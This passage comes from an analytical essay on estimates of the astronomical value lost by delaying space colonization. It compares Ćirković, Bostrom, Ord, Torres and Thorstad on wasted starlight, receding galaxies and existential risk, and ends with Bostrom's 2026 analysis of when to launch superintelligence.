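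The relevant region for someone who wants to maximize the tally is therefore everything the ships can reach, which may be far larger than the supercluster. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that ships travelling at half the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now up to 1.24 billion parsecs (about 4 billion light years) away. The stars in that region have a combined mass of about 5 × 10^48 kilograms, or 2.6 × 10^18 times the mass of the Sun. Some would burn out before anyone arrived, but the loss could still be hundreds of thousands of times larger than for the Local Supercluster.

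### The missing cosmological constant

Ćirković's formula for the loss does not include the cosmological constant, although the constant is central to his story about a civilization that suddenly sees a reason to colonize space. A century of starlight contains the same energy whether the expansion of the universe is speeding up or slowing down, and computers at 2.73 K could do the same amount of computation with it. The constant matters to the argument because it makes the total finite.

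The Local Group would separate from Virgo even without a cosmological constant. Hoffman and colleagues repeated their simulation for a universe with the same density of matter but no dark energy, and the Local Group still receded from Virgo, though at a roughly constant speed instead of an ever-increasing one. They conclude that structure stops growing mainly because there is too little matter. The constant makes the separation permanent by creating an event horizon.

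The horizon also causes a loss that Ćirković leaves out. If ships travelling at almost the speed of light leave a century late, the region they can ever reach shrinks by 100 light years in radius, measured at today's distances. That is a tiny fraction of the region's radius of about 17 billion light years, but a shell that wide across has an enormous volume. At the average density implied by Sandberg and colleagues' figures, the lost shell contains stars with a combined mass of several trillion Suns, comparable to that of all the stars in the Local Supercluster.

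This loss is hard to compare with wasted starlight because the ships would have needed about 300 billion years to reach these galaxies, and by then only the smallest stars would still be shining. The galaxies would be valuable mainly to a civilization that could get energy from dead stars and cold gas. A civilization with slower ships would lose a thinner shell of galaxies, and one content with the Local Group would lose none.

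### Would it be better to wait?

Since a joule supports more computation in a colder universe, a civilization might do best to save its energy until then. Sandberg and colleagues use this idea to explain why astronomers see no signs of aliens. They suggest that advanced civilizations expand early, secure the matter they want, and then shut down until the universe is cold. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer.

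They calculate that in about 1.4 trillion years the background radiation will cool to its minimum temperature, at which a joule supports about 10^30 times as much computation as it does today. Converting the Earth's mass alone into energy would then support more computation than converting the whole observable universe would now.

Probably no one could get the full benefit, because waste heat escapes very slowly near the temperature floor. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilization the size of a supercluster would have to pause for about 10^17 years after each bit it erased. If it tried to use all the supercluster's ordinary matter before protons decayed, in about 10^33 years, its own waste heat would keep it at 7.6 millionths of a kelvin. The gain over computing today would then be a factor of about 360,000, far less than 10^30.

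The prospect of getting more computation from each joule later is not a reason to delay colonization, because a civilization can only save energy that it controls. If each joule will support 360,000 times as much computation later, the loss from a century's delay grows by the same factor, from 5 × 10^46 seconds to about 2 × 10^52.

Sandberg and colleagues nevertheless see little need to save starlight. A star like the Sun radiates away less than 0.1% of its mass during its life, which they call "not a major energy waste" if a civilization can turn matter into energy by other means. The light that the Local Supercluster emits in a century is equivalent, by E = mc², to the mass of only about seven Suns. They argue that if the waste were serious, aestivating civilizations would have put out the stars or enclosed them to catch the light, and astronomers would have noticed.

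This is a big change from the *Forecast*, which counts only starlight as lost. The number of observer-moments lost is the same or larger, but it becomes a tiny share of what remains. How small that share is depends largely on whether anyone could convert ordinary matter completely into energy. Physicists have proposed ways of extracting energy from black holes, but nobody has tried them. If fusion is the best available source, stars are burning through the main fuel supply, and their light is a serious loss.

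Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that a civilization has no reason to postpone its computing. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, did much of the early work on the thermodynamics of computation. They treat negentropy as the basic resource, meaning the difference between a system's entropy and the maximum it could have with the same energy. Erasing a bit means moving its entropy somewhere else. This takes kT ln 2 of energy if the entropy goes into a large body of surroundings at temperature T, such as the background radiation. But the entropy can go into any system that is below its maximum entropy, and one bit of negentropy then erases one bit whatever the temperature of the background.

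Their example is a pair of objects at different temperatures. An ideal engine can use the flow of heat from the hotter object to the colder one to erase bits until the temperatures are equal. The number of bits it can erase is

N = (S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

where S is the initial entropy of the pair and S_max is the entropy once the temperatures match. The temperature of the background radiation does not appear, so waiting for it to fall achieves nothing. Nor does the civilization give up anything by starting early. It still has all the heat in the two objects, and can use the difference between them and the colder background later.

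Waiting does pay at that later stage. Suppose the whole store has reached a single temperature T_R, and the background is at a lower temperature T. Bennett and colleagues show that the store can then erase a number of bits proportional to

T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)

For a store at 273 K, this is about 94 today, with the background at 2.73 K, and would be about 9,990 if the background were a hundred times colder. A civilization that used each small temperature difference as soon as it appeared would get almost nothing beyond the first 94. It should therefore wait for the background to cool, but only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has brought that matter to a single temperature. Until then, it can trap some of the background radiation in a container as another place to put entropy.

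Sandberg and colleagues recognized that a civilization could erase information using something other than energy, such as an ordered collection of spinning particles, but they assumed it would usually have to do work to make one. Bennett and colleagues reply that the universe is full of matter out of equilibrium, which seems right, since any hot object near a cold one is an example. Their own model is also simple. It ignores how the background radiation thins out as space expands, and they say it's unclear whether even the late advantage of waiting would remain in a realistic model.

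The two sides disagree about when a civilization should spend its energy, but both want it to take control of matter early. Bennett and colleagues argue that when starlight escapes into space, a civilization loses both the computation the light could have powered now and the additional computation its heat could have powered in a colder universe. They add that the cooling background gives a civilization another reason to control as much of the universe as possible, including matter that is already cold and inert.

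## Whether the loss calls for speed or for safety

Nick Bostrom made Ćirković's figure well known by using it in an argument against haste. His essay "Astronomical Waste" (2003) cites the 2002 version of Ćirković's paper for the estimate that each century of delay loses about 10^46 human lives. Bostrom didn't trust the number, because it assumes that a civilization could use all the lost entropy, and no known technology comes close to that. He wanted a lower bound that relied only on machines engineers had already outlined.

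He started with 10^13 stars in the supercluster. A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform about 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain performs 10^17 or fewer. The number of simulated people who could be alive at once is therefore

10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

If each of them lives for about a century, a century's delay means 10^38 fewer lives. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom also supposed that each star could support 10^10 biological humans. On that assumption, a century's delay means 10^23 fewer lives, or about 30 trillion per second.

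Counted in lives, Ćirković's estimate of the loss is 2 × 10^37, about a fifth of Bostrom's 10^38, even though Bostrom meant his to be the more cautious estimate. Ćirković's original figure looks a hundred million times larger than Bostrom's because it counts seconds instead of lives.

The two estimates are close because two large differences nearly cancel. Bostrom's computers use about 1.5 million times as much energy per operation as Ćirković's use per bit. But his simulated people need only a millionth as many operations, because he counts only processing in the brain, while Dyson's figure of 10^23 bits includes the heat of the whole body. Most of the remaining gap comes from Bostrom's larger number of stars. Bostrom was right that Ćirković's computers are implausibly efficient, but their efficiency doesn't explain why 10^46 is too high.

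### What fraction is lost?

Even the lowest of these numbers seems to make haste urgent. With only biological humans, one day's delay costs more than 10^18 lives, millions of times the number of people who have ever lived. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed. A civilization that starts late loses what burned in the meantime, while one that dies out loses everything it would ever have had. Galaxies last for billions of years, and the delays that people can influence are years or decades. According to Bostrom, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. (An existential risk is the risk of an event that ends intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtails its potential.)

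Ćirković draws the opposite lesson. He warns that too much caution about colonizing space may deprive humanity of "a substantial fraction of all the possible observer-moments", and may already have done so. He doesn't calculate the fraction, although his inputs are enough to calculate it.

Ćirković puts the supercluster's ordinary matter at about 10^15 times the mass of the Sun. If all of it were hydrogen, fusion would release 0.7% of the mass as energy, or about 1.3 × 10^60 joules. The supercluster's stars, at 10^12 times the Sun's output, give off 1.2 × 10^46 joules a year. At that rate the fuel would last about 10^14 years, and a century's delay would use up 10^-12 of it. The same fraction of an 80-year life is about 2.5 thousandths of a second. Even 13 billion years of starlight at this rate would use only about 0.01% of the fuel, so the stars can't have burned a substantial fraction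 of it.

The size of the fuel stock is uncertain. Estimates of 10^15 solar masses for the supercluster usually include dark matter, and ordinary matter is only about a sixth of the total. Most ordinary matter is thin gas between the galaxies, which may be impossible to collect. If a civilization could use only the matter now in stars, it would lose something like one part in a billion of its fuel per century of delay. But the stock could also be several times larger. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, points out that matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light, eight times as much as fusion. Burnt-out stars could be used this way too.

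Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, also worked out how fast the region we can affect is shrinking. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, and each year about three of them pass permanently out of reach, which is about one part in 5 billion of the volume. If we delay by a century, we lose 2 × 10^-8 of the region, some 20,000 times the fraction lost as starlight. Losing 1% takes about 50 million years, and losing 20% takes a billion. These percentages are nearly the same for any ship travelling at between 2% and 100% of the speed of light.

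Ord sees no reason to rush, arguing that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the ships faster by one part in 5 billion, or improves the civilization's chance of surviving until launch by the same amount. The speed gain needed is even smaller, because the volume within reach grows as the cube of the speed. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) writes that "it is this relative reduction in our potential that matters."

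Fractions are the right measure for comparing delay with extinction, because both reduce the same total. But someone choosing between funding rockets and funding malaria treatment has to compare numbers of lives rather than fractions, and 10^37 lives per century of delay is an enormous number. The fractions show only that reducing the risk of extinction protects those lives better than hurrying does.

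### The risk of waiting

Delay can also be dangerous, because a civilization confined to one planet is easier to destroy. Ćirković recognizes this and adds a risk function to his tally:

Θ = ∫ f_risk(t) N(t) ⟨σ(t)⟩ dt, taken from t_min to t_max

Ćirković describes f_risk as the cumulative probability of existential risks up to time t, but his formula gives the expected tally only if f_risk is the probability that the civilization has survived until t. Under his description, if a civilization had a 90% chance of dying out before some date, the formula would count 90% of the observer-moments expected at that date, when it should count 10%. He also calls the operation a convolution, which would mean sliding one function past another and adding up the overlap, but the formula is an ordinary product.

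Suppose the risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000 per century until colonization and negligible afterwards. A century's delay then multiplies every later survival probability by 0.999, which reduces the expected tally by 0.1%. This is a billion times the loss from unused starlight. Ćirković says his estimate is an absolute lower limit because it leaves out existential risk, and he is right if colonization makes a civilization safer. The loss could then be a "substantial fraction", but it would come from extinction rather than wasted light.

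A risk of 1 in 1,000 is not extravagant. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, cites an estimate that humanity would last another 87,000 years if it faced only natural threats, which works out at about 1 in 870 per century. That estimate is best read as an upper limit on natural risk, and human technology adds dangers of its own. Ćirković gives a much lower figure for asteroids alone in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, about 1 in 100 million per year. Even this outweighs both the starlight and the receding galaxies:

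| Cause of loss | Fraction of the total lost through a century's delay |
|---|---|
| Unused starlight in the Local Supercluster | 10^-12 |
| Galaxies passing out of reach (Ord) | 2 × 10^-8 |
| Extinction by an asteroid | 10^-6 |
| Extinction at 1 in 1,000 per century | 10^-3 |

The risk of waiting also limits how long a delay can be worthwhile. If each century of waiting carries a 1 in 1,000 risk, then making colonization one percentage point safer is worth about ten centuries of delay. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years holds only if the percentage point is the gain in safety after subtracting the risk of waiting.

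Waiting can still be the better choice if it removes more risk than it adds. For example, a civilization that sets out now might have a 2% chance of ruining its future in the attempt, perhaps because it rushes a dangerous technology, and a century of preparation might halve that risk. If it leaves now, its chance of success is 98%. If it waits, and has a 99.9% chance of surviving the century, its chance of success is 0.999 × 0.99, or about 98.9%. The starlight lost in the meantime changes the result only in the twelfth decimal place.

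A civilization can also become safer without colonizing the Virgo cluster. Ord compares scattered settlements to the members of a species, which can die without the species dying out. Much of this protection would come from the first few settlements that could survive without Earth. A self-sufficient colony on Mars would survive an asteroid strike on Earth, though Gottlieb cites an estimate that building one that could feed a million people would take at least a century. So the argument from risk supports starting such settlements early, but it gives much less reason to hurry to other galaxies.

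### Would colonies fight?

All this assumes that colonization lowers the risk. Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, argued in the journal *Futures* in 2018 that colonization would probably raise it. A popular version of the article, published in Nautilus the same year, repeats Ćirković's estimate of 10^46 people per century.

Torres expects settlers on different worlds to evolve, and to redesign themselves, into separate species with different minds and values. They would find it hard to understand or trust each other. Each would arm itself in case the others attacked, and the others would see the weapons as a threat and arm themselves too. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when everyone wants peace.

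On Earth, governments keep individuals out of this trap, but Torres thinks space is too big for a government. The planet candidate Gliese 581 d is 20 light years away, so a ship at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to get there, and its report would take another 20 to come back. Deterrence would also fail, because with so many armed species nobody could be sure who had attacked, and it might then seem safest to strike first.

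Torres's *Futures* article concludes that "every second of delayed colonization" is "immensely desirable", in a passage that the philosopher John Danaher quotes in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018). Danaher presents Torres as answering Bostrom's call to colonize space as soon as possible, but Bostrom had argued that speed matters much less than safety. Bostrom and Torres both oppose haste, but they disagree about whether humanity should ever colonize space.

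Danaher is not persuaded. He thinks that people fight over scarce resources and nearby threats, and that colonies hundreds of light years apart would have neither. He also objects to Torres's rule of picking the option with the best worst case, because almost anything can look forbidden if one takes far-fetched disasters seriously. The rule also doesn't clearly favour Earth, because humanity could destroy itself here, and Torres accepts that the Sun will make the planet uninhabitable in about a billion years.

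Ćirković replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He defends his figure of 10^46 and argues that aggression, like the urge to spread, comes from natural selection and would fade in beings who no longer reproduce biologically. This doesn't answer the point about the security dilemma, since peaceful beings can fall into it too.

Ćirković's argument about the practicalities of war is better. An invading fleet would face defenders with far better supplies and information, and they could destroy whatever the invaders had come to take. Raiders would do better to use one of the billions of undefended stars. He also calculates that a weapon able to scatter the stars of the Milky Way would need about 6 × 10^50 joules, the mass-energy of more than 3,000 Suns, and would take tens of millions of years to work. This rules out Torres's galaxy-destroying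 weapons, at least if destroying a galaxy means pulling it apart, but killing the people who live in it could take much less energy.

Ćirković adds that Torres treats very different projects alike. Messages to Mars take minutes, so the problem of governing across thousands of light years is no reason to avoid settling the solar system. People who stay on Earth may also diverge into different kinds of beings, and they would be within easy reach of each other's weapons. Ćirković says that if diversity is too dangerous to allow in space, the same reasoning would justify suppressing it on Earth.

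He also argues that abandoning space would leave it to other species, some possibly hostile, and that there are good reasons to think intelligent life is fairly common. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of 10^46, which depends on humanity having the supercluster to itself.

Torres has shown that colonization might be dangerous, and Ćirković has shown that the danger is smaller than Torres suggests, but neither has a way to estimate it. If spreading to the stars added even a 1% chance of permanent disaster that more preparation could prevent, avoiding that risk would be worth far more than all the starlight lost in the next million years. By the end of his reply, Ćirković no longer relies on the number of lives at stake, and says that colonization doesn't need to be justified by its consequences at all.

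### If the danger never passes

Later writers have mostly replaced the loss per century with an estimate of how many people might ever live. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calculated that the stars within reach could support about 10^35 biological human lives, or 10^58 simulated ones. Gottlieb uses a much smaller figure from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. They assume a 1% chance that civilization lasts as long as the Earth stays habitable, about a billion years, with 10 billion people born each century. This gives an expected 10^15 future people without any colonies.

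A 1% chance of lasting a billion years may sound pessimistic, but it requires an average extinction risk of less than about 1 in 2 million per century. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who believe the risk is high should expect a much shorter future, and should therefore put a lower value on preventing extinction. His starting point is a simple model. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

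V = v(1 − r) / r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries, and removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 per century, removing all of this century's risk would raise the value from 999 centuries to 1,000. The gain is one century's worth of value in both cases, because the risk returns in the next century.

Thorstad's objection severely undermines the supercluster estimate. Even at half the speed of light, the voyage to Virgo would take a million centuries. At a constant risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, the chance of surviving that long is about 10^-434. Multiplying even 10^58 lives by this chance gives an expected number of practically zero. To have a 50% chance of arriving, a civilization would have to keep its risk below about 1 in 1.4 million per century for the whole journey.

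The usual reply is what philosophers call the time of perils hypothesis. On this view, humanity has powerful weapons but little experience in controlling them, and the risk will soon fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad agrees that this is the best way to defend the claim that reducing risk is enormously valuable, but he finds little evidence for the hypothesis.

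Colonization is one reason the risk might fall. If ten settlements each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of dying out in a given century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be 10^-30. But a war between them, or a weapon that spread from one to the next, could destroy them all. So whether the time of perils ends depends partly on whether Torres is right.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that the expected number of future lives remains huge if there is even a small chance that risk will fall almost to zero. A 1% chance of 10^58 lives is still 10^56 expected lives. To reject this conclusion, one would have to think that lasting safety is almost impossible, and Thorstad's doubts about the evidence don't go that far. But on this reply, surviving this century matters so much only because it might lead to an age in which survival is easy.

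A high risk of extinction may also weaken people's motivation to prevent it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents an economic model in which people become more impatient when they think humanity may die out, because they may have no chance to consume later. Parents can partly make up for their own mortality by having children who outlive them, but extinction would take the children too. Impatient people invest less in the future, including in preventing extinction. Although the model describes behavior and doesn't prescribe it, it counts against Ćirković's conjecture as a prediction, because a civilization that feels threatened may not plan for the long run.

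### Speed for people alive today

The case for safety over speed depends on counting people who don't exist yet. Bostrom noted in 2003 that the balance is different for someone who cares only about people alive now, because they will die if life-extending technology arrives too late. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he works out that balance for AI that far surpasses human abilities.

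In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, and they can expect about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the probability of failure. That is true for any x below about 97%. When Bostrom allows for safety research that makes a later launch less dangerous, some delay often becomes worthwhile, but usually only a few years. One of the models he cites, from 2021, gives a rule much like the one for the risk-weighted tally: wait until further safety work is reducing the risk of the launch no faster than other dangers are adding to it.

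The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had known Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, was shocked. In *Full speed ahead* (2026), he calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But Bostrom's paper doesn't retract "Astronomical Waste". Bostrom repeats in a footnote that, if future people count morally, very long delays can be best when they lower existential risk, and he leaves a new analysis on that basis for later work.
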